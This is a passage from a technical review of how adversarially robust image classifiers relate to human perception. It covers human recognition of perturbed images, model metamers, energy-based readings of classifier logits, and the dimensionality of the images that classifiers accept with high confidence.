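The 90% figure alone can't show whether a picture of a dog has come to look like a bird or has become unrecognisable. A rater who could make out nothing would still have to choose one of nine options, and choosing at random would miss the original class 89% of the time.

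### Steering people towards a chosen class

The second experiment is better evidence because PGD raised the probability of a target class and the team counted how often people chose that class. At a budget of 30, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. If people guessed evenly among the nine labels whenever they failed to see the target, they recognised it in about 55% of cases. Blending in a photograph of the target class, within the same budget, had no noticeable effect.

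Gaziv and colleagues also estimated the budget at which people began to choose the target more than 10% of the time. This threshold is low, but it is well above the rate for unaltered photographs. People misclassified 11.6% of those, which would be about 1.5% for each of the eight wrong classes if the errors were spread evenly.

| Method | Budget needed (l2) | Budget ÷ training radius |
|---|---|---|
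| Network trained at 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Network trained at 10 | 11 | 1.1 |
| Blending in a photograph | 47 | – |
| Network trained at 1 | 196 | 196 |
| Ordinary network | Not reached | – |

The figures of 47 and 196 lie outside the range of 0 to 30 that the paper gives for this calculation, so they are best taken as a ranking. Even so, the last column shows that people don't start to see the target at a fixed multiple of the training radius. Raising the radius from 1 to 3 made a very large difference, but raising it from 3 to 10 made no difference or was slightly harmful. That fits the rise and decline in alignment that Srinivas and colleagues measured without human raters, although three radii are too few to locate a peak.

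The effect also holds for photographs from outside ImageNet. With the radius-3 network, people chose the target 51% of the time when the starting pictures showed the same nine classes but came from elsewhere, and 55% when they were arbitrary pictures from the internet and social media. Networks trained with an l-infinity radius were much less effective at steering people than those trained with an l2 radius.

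### The twofold gap

PGD exploits the particular weaknesses of the network that guides the search, so that network is a poor standard of comparison for people. Gaziv and colleagues therefore compared people with a surrogate model that had the same design and training but different random starting parameters. People typically needed about twice the perturbation to miss the original class as often as the radius-3 surrogate did.

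People reached a rate of about 90% at a budget of 30, so by this ratio the surrogate reached it at roughly 15. For example, if the surrogate stops labelling a photograph of a dog "dog" at a distance of 8 and most people stop calling it a dog at 16, then between those distances the surrogate mislabels the photograph but most people don't. The interval is probably wider for the guiding network, which should change its label at a smaller distance than the surrogate.

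A smaller search budget is not always safer. At very small budgets, the network and people agree on the old class. As the budget grows, the network switches to the new class first, and the two disagree. At larger budgets, people often switch too. The disagreement can be greatest at a moderate budget, where the score for "dog" has already collapsed but a person checking the picture still sees little wrong with the dog.

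The factor of two is an average for one family of networks. For some pictures the interval may be close to zero, since Bartoldson and colleagues found CIFAR-10 attacks inside the training radius that misled both people and the network. A larger training radius doesn't seem to close the gap. Gaziv and colleagues saw no significant qualitative difference in how well people and networks matched when they raised the radius from 3 to 10.

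### Raising the score of the correct class

An optimiser can also raise the score of the class a photograph already shows. In *L-WISE*, Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024) did this by maximising the logit of the correct class on a robust ResNet-50. They showed 62 people images for only 17 milliseconds each, which made the task hard, and asked them to choose among 16 kinds of animal. Accuracy rose from 75% on the original photographs to 84% at a budget of 20. Three standard ways of improving contrast and lighting did not significantly improve accuracy, although they changed the pictures more.

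The gains appeared to level off as the budget grew, but the logit can keep rising after people have stopped benefiting. The gains were also larger for harder photographs, which must be partly because easy photographs leave little to improve.

A second experiment gives good evidence that the added features belong to the class. Volunteers learned to tell four similar species of moth apart from labelled examples, then took a test on unaltered photographs. One group's early examples were altered to raise the classifier's score for the correct species, with a budget that started at 8 and halved after each block of trials. That group got 58% right, compared with 47% for a control group and 25% for guessing. If the changes had only added patterns the network happened to respond to, they should not have helped people with ordinary photographs.

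Larger budgets made the images less varied. When Talbot and colleagues strongly raised the score for "benign mole" on medical photographs of skin, the moles tended to turn into smooth, uniform blobs that looked alike. The blobs make the difference from melanoma obvious, but they hide how much real moles vary.

### Different pictures, same responses

All these experiments follow the gradient from a photograph and look at where it leads. A classifier's score could still be unreliable elsewhere, because many other pictures may receive the same score. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, searched for such pictures. A model metamer is a picture that produces nearly the same activations as a given photograph at a chosen layer of a network. The team started from noise and ran gradient descent on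 the pixels for 24,000 steps to minimise

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

Here A lists the photograph's activations at that layer, and A′ lists the metamer's. Each layer of these networks depends only on the ones before it, so two pictures that match at one layer also match at every later one. A metamer made at the last layer has nearly the same logits as the photograph, so no score computed from those logits can separate the two.

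People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of noise, and chose among 16 categories. Metamers from the early layers of ordinary networks closely resemble the original photographs, and people recognised them. Recognition fell layer by layer and was close to the chance level of about 6% by the last layer. Many metamers from the late layers looked like noise, although the networks still gave them the same labels as the photographs. This happened in all ten ordinary networks in the main comparison, including five trained on larger datasets.

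Adversarial training made metamers from all five networks significantly more recognisable, but those from late layers remained harder to recognise than photographs, and some stayed unrecognisable. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. This is consistent with the good results Kaur and colleagues had with randomised smoothing, which trains on far stronger noise.

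More robust networks did not reliably produce more recognisable metamers. Feather and colleagues compared 25 adversarially trained networks and found a correlation of only 0.31, not statistically significant, between robustness and the recognisability of last-layer metamers. In another comparison, people recognised one network's metamers much more often than those of an equally robust network. The first network had extra filtering to stop fine detail from turning into false patterns when the network shrinks its internal maps.

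The failures seem largely specific to each network. When people could not recognise a metamer, other networks usually could not classify it correctly either. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) reports that matching several networks at once, by switching between them every few steps, can produce recognisable metamers even for late layers.

In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025) looked for pictures that keep a class's logit high while differing as much as possible from a reference picture. They used an evolutionary search over the inputs of an image generator, and 25 people sorted the results into 12 classes. For a ResNet-50 trained at an l2 radius of 3, people recognised the highest-scoring pictures about as well as photographs. Someone who saw only these pictures would think the robust network's score matched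 human perception very well.

The results for more distant pictures were less reassuring, and they depended on how the search measured distance. People recognised the robust network's pictures best when the search maximised distance in pixels, and less well when it maximised the difference between activations in a middle or deep layer. An ordinary network's pictures were most recognisable when the search used a deep layer, so the robust network's lead shrank with depth but never disappeared.

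Pixel distance is a poor guide to when recognition fails. A separate run used the robust network's highest-scoring pictures as references. The search in pixel space started from random generator inputs and ended 271 away from these references on average, about twice the typical distance between photographs, yet the logit fell by only about a third. However, Tausani and colleagues' generator favours natural-looking pictures, which ascent on raw pixels does not.

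In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) also moved pictures far from the originals while keeping the network's label. At an l2 distance of about 16 on CIFAR-10, an ordinary network still gave every picture its original label with nearly 100% confidence, while a second network recognised only 49% of them. A pilot with five people also found a gap between people and the network.

The attack still worked on adversarially trained networks, but this is weaker evidence against robust networks than it sounds. The attack succeeds whenever the network keeps its label at the required distance, and a robust network might keep it because the picture has gained real features of the class. Borji's 49% is for pictures made with an ordinary network.

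### What choosing a label can show

Gaziv's supplement compares viewing times from 17 to 800 milliseconds at a budget of 20. The effects persisted at 800 milliseconds, four times as long as people had in the main experiment, so short viewing times are not a serious objection to the results. However, nobody in the study had unlimited time, and slow inspection might reveal faults that a glance would miss.

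Forced choice is a bigger problem, because a person who sees a patch of fur and two dark spots may choose "dog" only because the other eight labels fit even less well. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that offering 16 options inflates recognition in the same way, since people can beat chance even on severely distorted pictures. When Gaziv's team started from uniform noise, people chose the target 70% of the time, more often than when the team started from photographs, but the pictures for some classes were often unconvincing.

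In an experiment described by Google DeepMind (2024), researchers showed people two slightly altered versions of a picture and asked which was more like a cat. Neither version looked like a cat, and people typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. They still chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. A label chosen above chance can therefore reflect an influence too weak for people to notice.

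Confidence ratings help separate recognition from guesswork. Reznik and colleagues let people take as long as they liked and mark each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing. When people were certain, their answers matched the majority of other observers about 93% of the time. Even when people were unanimous, one of the two networks used to select the picture always disagreed with them, so those disagreements cannot all come from pictures too ambiguous to label. Among the 17 robust networks that were not used to make the pictures, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people any better.

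None of these studies asked people whether an altered picture could pass for a photograph, and people may give a picture the expected label even if it doesn't look real. When Gaziv and colleagues altered pictures towards two classes at once, such as frog and bird, the results often combined features of both that people recognised. Such a picture can get both labels without resembling any real animal. They have released their altered pictures and the raters' answers, so anyone could now show the same pictures to new raters and ask which ones look real.

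## Why long gradient ascent ends in unrealistic images

Long runs of gradient ascent tend to exaggerate the chosen class until the image, though it may still be recognisable, no longer looks like a photograph. Flaws in the network explain part of this. Even a perfect classifier would cause it, though, because a class's probability depends on how clearly a picture shows that class rather than another, and the pictures that show it most clearly are not the most common ones.

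### One picture through a long run

In *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024) tracked the logits during ascent on CIFAR-10. They started from the average picture of a class plus a random mixture of the main ways its pictures vary, which already gave plausible colours and a rough layout. Ascent on the class's logit then filled in finer detail. Over 150 steps, this logit rose and settled near the average for real training pictures of the class, while the logits of the other classes fell.

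It is reasonable to expect that raising the logit beyond that average will stop making the picture look more like a photograph. Up to that point, the logit is getting closer to a typical photograph's, but beyond it the picture has more of whatever raises the logit than a typical photograph has. This is only a rough guide, because Feather and colleagues found unrecognisable pictures with nearly the same logits as photographs.

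How soon gradient ascent produces unrealistic images depends on the network. With standard adversarial training, colours became saturated sooner than with TRADES, and features of the class then dominated the rest of the image. If the search has no distance limit, its only constraint is that pixel values must stay between 0 and 1.

### Faults in the finished pictures

The starting point also affects the colours. When Mirza and colleagues ran ascent on a single network from random noise, they got saturated colours and no object shape. Gaussian seeds like those of Santurkar and colleagues gave coherent pictures of the right class, but still with heavily saturated colours.

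A classifier can give a high score to an image that doesn't show a whole object. In *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) started from noise and raised the probability of "car" above 90%. On an ordinary network, the result was unstructured noise. On a network adversarially trained at an l2 radius of 0.5, the result had some structure but still looked unrealistic.

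Parts of an object can also multiply, as in the overlapping solar dishes that Kaur and colleagues produced. An image of a terrier had fewer extra ears when each gradient was estimated from a single noisy copy than when it was estimated from many. Using many copies makes the gradient more accurate, so this suggests that the extra ears came from the score itself, though the evidence is only one picture.

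The images can also lose variety. Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* that robust classifiers are limited in how well they can balance the quality of generated images against their variety. The lookalike moles that Talbot and colleagues produced are an extreme case.

Most of this evidence consists of example pictures. They establish that the faults occur, but not how often.

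### Distinctive rather than typical

Bayes' rule, in the form that Ganz and colleagues used to build their reference gradients, explains why exaggeration pays:

∇ log p(y|x) = ∇ log p(x|y) − ∇ log p(x)

Here p(x|y) is the density of picture x among pictures of class y, and p(x) is its density among all pictures. Because of the minus sign, ascent on the probability moves away from pictures that are common overall, so it favours features that distinguish the class over features that are typical of it.

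Natural lighting is as common in photographs of goldfinches as in other photographs, so its contributions to the two terms roughly cancel. Yellow plumage is far more common in goldfinch photographs, so its contribution remains. A bird yellower than any real goldfinch would be rare among goldfinch photographs, but it may be even rarer among other photographs, in which case its probability of being a goldfinch keeps rising. This could explain the oversaturated colours, although Mirza and colleagues did not test this explanation.

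Ascent on the ideal classifier of Srinivas and colleagues also would not correct features that the classes share, because the classifier has no gradient with respect to them. If cats and dogs appear against the same range of backgrounds, an implausible background would stay implausible however long the ascent ran.

### Two classes on a line

The effect already appears when each "picture" is a single number x. Suppose class A follows a bell curve centred on −1 and class B one centred on +1. Both have variance 1, and the classes are equally common. Bayes' rule gives the probability of B as

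p(B|x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

| x | Probability of B | Density of x within B | Gradient of log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.119 | 0.054 | 1.76 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.242 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.399 | 0.238 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.242 | 0.036 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.054 | 0.0049 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.00013 | 0.00009 |

The density of B peaks at x = 1, but the probability of B keeps rising as x increases. At x = 5 the probability is about 0.99995, while the density has fallen to about 0.00013, roughly 3,000 times below its peak. B is still the right answer there, because the density of A is about 22,000 times lower than that of B. The probability compares the two classes on the assumption that x belongs to one of them, so it can be close to 1 even when x is a very strange example of either.

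At x = 5, the gradient of log p(x|B) is −4 and the gradient of log p(x) is about −4.00009. Following either one alone would move x back towards the data. The full gradient is the first minus the second, so these pulls almost cancel, and the remaining 0.00009 or so moves x slightly further from the data.

Gradient ascent therefore leads to implausible inputs even when the classifier is computed from both exact densities, so an unrealistic result does not by itself show that a network has learned the wrong concept. A feature that doesn't belong to the class is better evidence. For example, one of Santurkar and colleagues' classifiers seemed to associate blue sky with horses.

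How far ascent runs depends on the other classes. If A has a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the probability of B peaks at about 80% near x = 1.67, where the density of B is still 80% of its maximum. Further out, A's wider bell curve falls more slowly than B's, so A eventually becomes more probable. A sufficiently broad alternative class can therefore stop ascent at fairly ordinary examples. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet have no class for "none of these" or "not a real photograph" that could do this.

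Bell curves have some density everywhere, but the distribution of realistic pictures may not. Srinivas and colleagues point out that if all real pictures lie on a thin manifold, every class has zero density off it, and Bayes' rule no longer defines the ideal classifier there. They avoid this by adding a little noise to the data, which gives it some density everywhere. The example on a line therefore explains exaggeration along the manifold, such as a goldfinch that is too yellow. Far off the manifold, there may be no correct probability for the network to match, and the score depends on how the network extrapolates. Both effects may be present in the same unrealistic picture, and we can't tell them apart by looking at it.

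### The logit and the probability

The logit and the log-probability have different gradients. With z for the logits, as before, the gradient of the log-probability of class y is

∇ log p_y = (1 − p_y) × (∇z_y − weighted average of ∇z_k over the other classes)

Each other class is weighted by its share of the remaining probability. The factor 1 − p_y is close to 1 early in a run, when the target class is improbable. It falls to 0.01 when the class reaches 99% and 0.0001 at 99.99%, so the gradient shrinks as the probability nears 1. The gradient of the logit, ∇z_y, does not include this factor.

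Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, saw the effect while generating CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images. They split the gradient of the log-probability into two terms: the gradient of class y's logit, ∇z_y, minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. At first ∇z_y was larger, but the two terms became much closer as the run went on. This happens because, when almost all the probability belongs to class y, the average is close to ∇z_y, so the two terms nearly cancel.

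If each step is proportional to the gradient, ascent slows as the gradient shrinks. On the line, with steps of 0.1 times the gradient, ascent from x = −1 takes about 28 steps to reach the peak of B at x = 1 and about 55,000 to reach x = 5. But this slowing depends on the probability nearing 1, not on the image becoming unrealistic, so it could equally happen too late or before the image clearly resembles anything.

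Normalised steps divide the gradient by its length. This cancels the factor 1 − p_y, so every step covers the same distance, even when the picture is already at 99.99%. With steps of 0.1, ascent on the line reaches 1 after 20 steps and 5 after 60. Kaur and colleagues used steepest descent, which has steps of fixed length. The usual l-infinity form of PGD also moves every pixel value by a fixed amount, however small the gradient is.

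Normalising the gradient does not change its direction, which still depends on the difference between the target class and its rivals. Late in a run, most of the probability not assigned to the target often belongs to one similar class. Ascent on the probability then exaggerates the differences between, say, a terrier and the breed most like it. Ascent on the logit does not subtract the rivals' gradients, although the network learned that logit through training that compares classes.

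Whether ascending the logit leads to better pictures depends on which logits the classifier has learned, and the probabilities don't determine this. In the one-dimensional example, the logits −x for A and x for B give exactly the right probabilities. The logits −(x + 1)²/2 and −(x − 1)²/2, which are the two log densities up to a constant, give the same probabilities. Ascent on x never stops, while ascent on −(x − 1)²/2 stops at 1, the most typical member of B. Since the probabilities are identical, training on labels alone gives no reason to prefer the second pair.

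The logit seems to work better than the log-probability in practice. Kaur and colleagues preferred the pictures it produced, but they used steps of 0.7 for the logit and 2.0 for the log-probability, and averaging over noisy copies gives an unbiased gradient only for the logit. Zhu and colleagues also got better pictures of ships from the logit. They used an adversarially trained network without smoothing, so a biased gradient estimate cannot explain their result. Both groups compared the pictures by eye.

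### Classifiers as energy-based models

One proposed explanation is that the logits of a robust network do contain information about densities. It treats the classifier as an energy-based model, which gives each picture a number called its energy and defines the picture's probability density as

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

Lower energy means higher density. Z is the total of exp(−E) over all possible pictures. Nobody can compute Z for a large network, but comparing the densities of two pictures does not require it.

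Grathwohl and colleagues pointed out that one can read any classifier this way without changing the network. They take the logit as minus the energy of a picture and a class together, and add up the classes to get the density of the picture alone:

p(x, y) = exp(z_y) / Z

p(x) = (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ)) / Z

Dividing the joint density p(x, y) by the marginal density p(x) cancels Z and gives the usual softmax probability. The joint energy is E(x, y) = −z_y, and the marginal energy is E(x) = −log Σ exp(z_k). For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the marginal energy is about −2.41. Adding 10 to all three leaves the class probabilities unchanged but makes the implied density of the image about 22,000 times higher. Unlike ordinary training, energy-based training uses this freedom to shift all the logits together.

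In this notation, the cross-entropy loss is E(x, y) − E(x). Changing the picture to reduce this loss lowers the joint energy E(x, y) but raises the marginal energy E(x). This is Bayes' rule again, with the network's own densities. Ascent on the logit lowers only E(x, y). If the energies were accurate, this ascent would lead to the most probable picture of the class instead of the most distinctive one.

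### Why robust training might shape the energy

Training an energy-based model lowers the energy of real pictures and raises the energy of pictures the model generates. Zhu and colleagues argue that adversarial training reaches a similar result in a different way. The attack finds pictures with high joint energy near a photograph, and the parameter update lowers their energy, leaving it low and flat around the photograph.

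Their measurements during 50 passes through CIFAR-10 agree with this for the joint energy, which attacks raised and updates lowered. The updates' effect on the marginal energy fluctuated around zero, as expected if the loss constrains that energy only weakly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that leaving out the marginal term gave better pictures because the term adds noise unrelated to the label.

The account also suggests that long ascent could go wrong because adversarial training smooths the energy near photographs but does not specifically raise the energy of distant, implausible pictures. Ascent may therefore begin well but end in a low-energy region that contains no real pictures. Zhu and colleagues mapped the energy around one CIFAR-10 photograph in two random directions, and even in this small area the robust network's lowest-energy point was some distance from the photograph. The map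 does not show the energy farther away.

If what matters is finding and lowering high energies, random noise should also work, but less efficiently, because few random directions raise the energy much. Zhu and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on noisy pictures and generated images from them. Objects were hard to recognise at a noise strength of 8 levels out of 255. The shape of a ship was visible at 16, and cars, birds and ships were recognisable at 24. The classifiers nevertheless had almost the same accuracy on unaltered pictures. These results fit both the prediction and the off-manifold account of Srinivas and colleagues, who found the same kind of alignment in networks trained to tolerate noise.

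### Testing the energies

If the implied density p(x) were accurate, it could be used to detect when ascent leaves the range of real pictures. Energy-based training aims to assign low energy to training data and high energy to unlikely pictures such as adversarial examples, according to *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025). Ordinary classifiers can do the reverse. In *Exploring the Connection between Robust and Generative Models*, Beadini and Masi (2023) found that untargeted attacks, which only lower the probability of the correct class, produce pictures with a higher implied density than real ones, and that stronger attacks raise it further.

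On a non-robust CIFAR-10 network, Mirza and colleagues found the opposite for a targeted attack, which raises the probability of a chosen class. The attack lowered the implied density p(x), as expected from the minus sign in Bayes' rule. The two results make p(x) a poor warning sign on such networks, because it can rise or fall depending on the kind of attack.

More robust networks have smoother energies. Mirza and colleagues compared published CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 49% to 71%, and the difference in energy between a picture and its attacked version shrank towards zero as accuracy rose. One might then expect the most robust networks to generate the best pictures. Their results for l-infinity networks, all using the same method of ascent, do not bear this out:

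| Network | Robust accuracy | Inception Score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 49.25% | 7.96 | 72.15 |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 7.19 | 72.51 |
| MART, which gives misclassified pictures extra weight | 56.29% | 8.11 | 66.98 |
| TRADES with millions of synthetic pictures | 70.69% | 7.66 | 97.38 |

The most robust network had the worst FID. Networks trained with TRADES needed more steps to produce meaningful images, so some of the differences may depend on when a run stops. The choice of norm mattered more. With l2 training, the standard network had an FID of 45.19 and the one trained on synthetic images had an FID of 30.74, so in this case the extra data went with better images. Smooth energy near photographs is evidently not enough to predict the result of a long run.

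Comparing starting points also tests the energies. A sampler that follows an accurate density for long enough produces the same distribution of pictures wherever it starts. But for one l-infinity network, FID was 357 from random noise and 65 from Gaussian seeds. Either the runs were far too short, or the energy matches the density poorly away from the data. In either case, much of the good pictures' quality comes from the seeds.

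Zhu and colleagues tried to measure directly how well the gradient of the energy matches that of the true density. They used a quantity from score matching, a method of fitting densities through their gradients, and averaged it over real pictures:

½‖∇E(x, y)‖² − Tr(∇²E(x, y))

Tr(∇²E) is the sum of the energy's second derivatives, one for each pixel value. It averaged 6.97 for an ordinary network and 2.83 for an adversarially trained one. The average was 0.330 for the joint model of Grathwohl and colleagues, which they trained on both labels and densities, and 0.023 for JEAT, a method by Zhu and colleagues that combines density training with attacks on the joint energy. Lower values are better, so Zhu and colleagues conclude that JEAT's gradients match best.

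That conclusion is doubtful. The numbers may have fallen only because the energy became flatter. A perfectly flat energy contains no information about pictures, yet it scores exactly 0, which is better than all four networks. An exact match would score below 0.

FID gives firmer support for training on densities. In the same comparison, it was 60.90 for the adversarially trained network, 38.40 for Grathwohl and colleagues' joint model and 38.24 for JEAT. Mirza and colleagues also list a version of JEAT without the density term, which had an FID of 56.85. Using the joint energy for both attacks and ascent therefore improved FID slightly, and most of the improvement seems to come from training the network on p(x). Yin, Zhang and colleagues warn in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training* that such joint models often train unstably and produce poor pictures.

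### The most probable picture is not a typical one

Even accurate energies would not make unlimited ascent safe. In high dimensions, the point of highest density can be very different from typical samples. Suppose the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image followed independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density would peak where every value is 0, but nearly all samples would lie at a distance of about √3072 ≈ 55.4 from that peak. Ascent on the density would therefore end at an image that sampling would almost never produce.

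Real pictures do not follow such a simple distribution, but Grathwohl and colleagues saw something similar in their joint model. Within each class, the generated pictures with the highest implied density had white backgrounds and a centred object, while those with the lowest had colourful backgrounds. Across all classes, the 100 pictures with the highest density were cars. The model seemed to assign higher density to simple pictures and to cars, but being simple or showing a car does not make a picture more realistic.

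They also tested whether the implied density could tell CIFAR-10 pictures from those of other datasets. A random CIFAR-10 picture had the higher density 67% of the time against house numbers, 67% against the related dataset CIFAR-100 and 75% against celebrity faces, where guessing would give 50%. Scoring pictures by the length of the density's gradient instead, with shorter gradients counted as more realistic, raised these figures to 83%, 82% and 79%. They reasoned that a picture on a narrow peak has high density but steep slopes around it, so little probability lies nearby.

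The standard way to draw typical pictures instead of climbing to the peak is Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each step:

new x = x − (α/2)∇E(x) + noise of variance α

The noise keeps the picture from settling at the peak. With small enough steps and enough time, the resulting pictures follow the density. But steps large enough to make useful progress would require so much noise that it would overwhelm the gradient. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore set α to 2 and used noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, about 1/140 of what the formula requires. This makes the procedure much closer to plain gradient ascent than to sampling.

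## Ascent from random noise and the size of the accepted set

Most of the convincing pictures so far began as photographs or blends of photographs. When Mirza and colleagues started from random noise, the results from one l-infinity network were far worse. Starting from noise removes any help from the starting picture and also reaches parts of pixel space that a run from a photograph may never reach.

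Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise to study how many different pictures a network confidently assigns to a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all pictures with pixel values between 0 and 1 that the network assigns to that class with a probability above 0.9. This report calls it the accepted set, which is plainer and avoids confusion with the manifold of realistic pictures.

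The accepted set cannot be listed in full, so the study sampled it. Each sample starts as an image whose 3,072 values are drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Gradient ascent then raises the log-probability of the target class, clipping any value that leaves the allowed range, and stops when the probability passes 0.9. The main experiments used CIFAR-10 and about a million samples per estimate.

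Plain ascent sometimes failed, mostly on the more robust networks. The team then added random noise to the steps or used momentum, which carries part of the previous step into the next. The search never succeeded in two cases, including "horse" on the network of Bartoldson and colleagues, the most robust of the 18 studied.

### Counting dimensions

The samples form a cloud of points in pixel space. The cloud spreads more in some directions than in others, and the eigenvalues λ of its covariance matrix are the variances along its main axes. The participation ratio turns them into an effective number of dimensions:

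participation ratio = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Suppose three axes have variances of 4, 1 and 1. The variances sum to 6 and their squares sum to 18, so the ratio of the squared sum to the sum of squares is 36/18 = 2. Three equal variances would give 3, and a cloud that varies along only one axis would give 1.

The second estimate divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. If the samples lie on a surface of d dimensions, this ratio exceeds a value μ with probability μ⁻ᵈ. It exceeds 1.1 about 39% of the time in 10 dimensions, but only 0.007% in 100. In high dimensions the method needs an impossible number of samples and underestimates the dimension, so its large values are lower bounds.

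For photographs of a single CIFAR-10 class, the participation ratio is about 10 and the neighbour estimate is about 20. For the pictures that a standard, non-robust network accepts, they are about 3,060 and at least 500. On ImageNet, with a threshold of 0.8, the participation ratio is about 20 for photographs and over 130,000, out of a possible 150,528, for the pictures that a standard ResNet-50 accepts.

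A participation ratio of 10 does not mean that ten numbers are enough to describe a photograph of a dog. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) reports that keeping only as many axes as the participation ratio typically preserves 70–80% of the variance. The rest can include much of the detail that makes a dog recognisable. Still, the gap between 10 and 3,060 is far too large for this alone to explain.

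### The trend over 18 networks

Salvatore and colleagues repeated the measurement on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different robust accuracies at an l-infinity radius of 8/255. The participation ratio fell clearly as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust networks. ImageNet networks showed a similar trend.

The samples also began to show recognisable objects, but only in a few cases:

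| Robust accuracy | Recognisable samples | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | About 3,060 on average |
| 43.21% | None | 1,397 to 3,016, depending on class |
| 60.04% | Dog, horse | 307 and 289 |
| 71.07% | Horse, dog, deer | 140, 133 and 80 |

Every recognisable sample came from a class with one of the lowest dimensions for its network. Most samples from the other classes looked like noise, even on the network with 71% robust accuracy. The researchers judged the samples by eye, so there is no recognition rate to compare with those from the human experiments.

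The robust networks' samples spanned fewer dimensions but were not much closer to photographs in other ways. Their main axes lined up with those of photographs only slightly better than random axes would. In photographs, broad patterns are much stronger than fine ones, and power is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the spatial frequency. The standard network's samples had about equal power at every frequency, as static does, and the robust networks' samples were between static and photographs.

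### What the samples inherit from the noise

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a standard network's accepted set fills nearly all of pixel space, so any picture is close to one accepted as any given class. They believe this is why adversarial examples exist, and that a network will not be robust until its accepted sets have about as few dimensions as the sets people accept.

The figure of 3,060 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because the starting noise would give almost the same answer. For pure noise, an approximation by Chun and colleagues amounts to

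1/measured ratio ≈ 1/number of pictures + 1/number of pixel values

A million noise pictures with 3,072 values each would therefore measure about 3,063. At ImageNet size they would measure about 130,800, again close to the standard network's result. Ascent on a standard network needs to move the noise only a very short way to reach 0.9, so the samples keep nearly all their original variety.

This shows that an accepted picture lies close to almost any noise picture, which is a serious fault in itself, but the shape of the accepted set remains unknown. The pictures whose values are all exactly 0 or 1, for example, are isolated points with no dimensions and no volume, yet random samples of them would have a participation ratio of nearly 3,072.

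Strictly speaking, the accepted sets of robust and standard networks have the same dimension. A network's probability changes continuously with the picture, so if it is above 0.9 for one picture, it is also above 0.9 for all pictures within some tiny distance. Any non-empty accepted set therefore extends in all 3,072 directions. A ratio of 250 means the samples vary strongly in relatively few of these directions.

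An experiment with CLIP, a network that matches pictures to text, also suggests that the noise dominates the measurement. Salvatore and colleagues sampled pictures that CLIP matched closely to "a photo of a bedroom" and others that it matched to a string of random letters. Both sets had a participation ratio above 135,000, and all the samples looked like noise. The required similarity was 0.6. Real photographs typically reach about 0.3 for a simple description, so most photographs of bedrooms would not have qualified.

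### Dimension, distance and volume

Inferring volume from dimension requires a further assumption about size. A box inside pixel space with sides 0.99 long in all 3,072 directions has a participation ratio of 3,072, but it occupies only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the space. With sides of 0.5, the share is about 10⁻⁹²⁵. The participation ratio is the same for both boxes because it depends only on the relative sizes of the variances.

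The same problem affects the distance to the set. Salvatore and colleagues modelled an accepted set as a filled ellipsoid with d dimensions and a typical radius R, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a noise picture to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

More dimensions bring the accepted set close only if the set is also large. With D = 3,072 and d = 0, the ellipsoid is a single point and the squared distance is 512. For a ball with all 3,072 dimensions and a radius of 1, the squared distance is still about 467. It falls to about zero if the radius is 22.6 or more.

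Their direct measurements of distance are more informative. The average squared distance from the noise to the accepted picture was close to zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. A squared distance of 600 is an l2 distance of about 24, which is 14 times the largest l2 change that an l-infinity radius of 8/255 allows. The nearest accepted picture may be closer, because ascent does not necessarily find it. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter and varied across networks in much the same way. The robust networks therefore resist being pushed to a confident answer far outside their training radius, but most of them eventually give one to a picture without a recognisable object.

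One could estimate the volume of the accepted set by counting how many noise images score above 0.9 before any ascent. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured something similar in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. On smoothed noise, their ordinary CIFAR-10 network gave the most probable class an average probability of 82.5%. High confidence therefore seems common on noise, but the average does not give the share of images that score above 0.9.

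### How the sampler affects the answer

Because ascent stops at 0.9, each sample lies just inside the edge of the accepted set, usually in a part that is easy to reach from noise. Pictures deeper inside the set, including many photographs, may never appear. The samples also don't show whether a longer run would make them more or less recognisable.

A threshold of 0.9 is stricter for robust networks than for standard ones. According to Salvatore and colleagues, standard CIFAR-10 networks often give real pictures a probability of 95% or more, so 0.9 is below the score of a typical photograph. Robust networks give the correct class only 60–70% on pictures they classify correctly, which puts 0.9 well above a typical photograph's score. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (2022) also found that robust networks are generally less confident. Matching the threshold to each network's scores on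 photographs would stop the robust networks' runs earlier and nearer the noise, which would probably weaken the trend in dimension.

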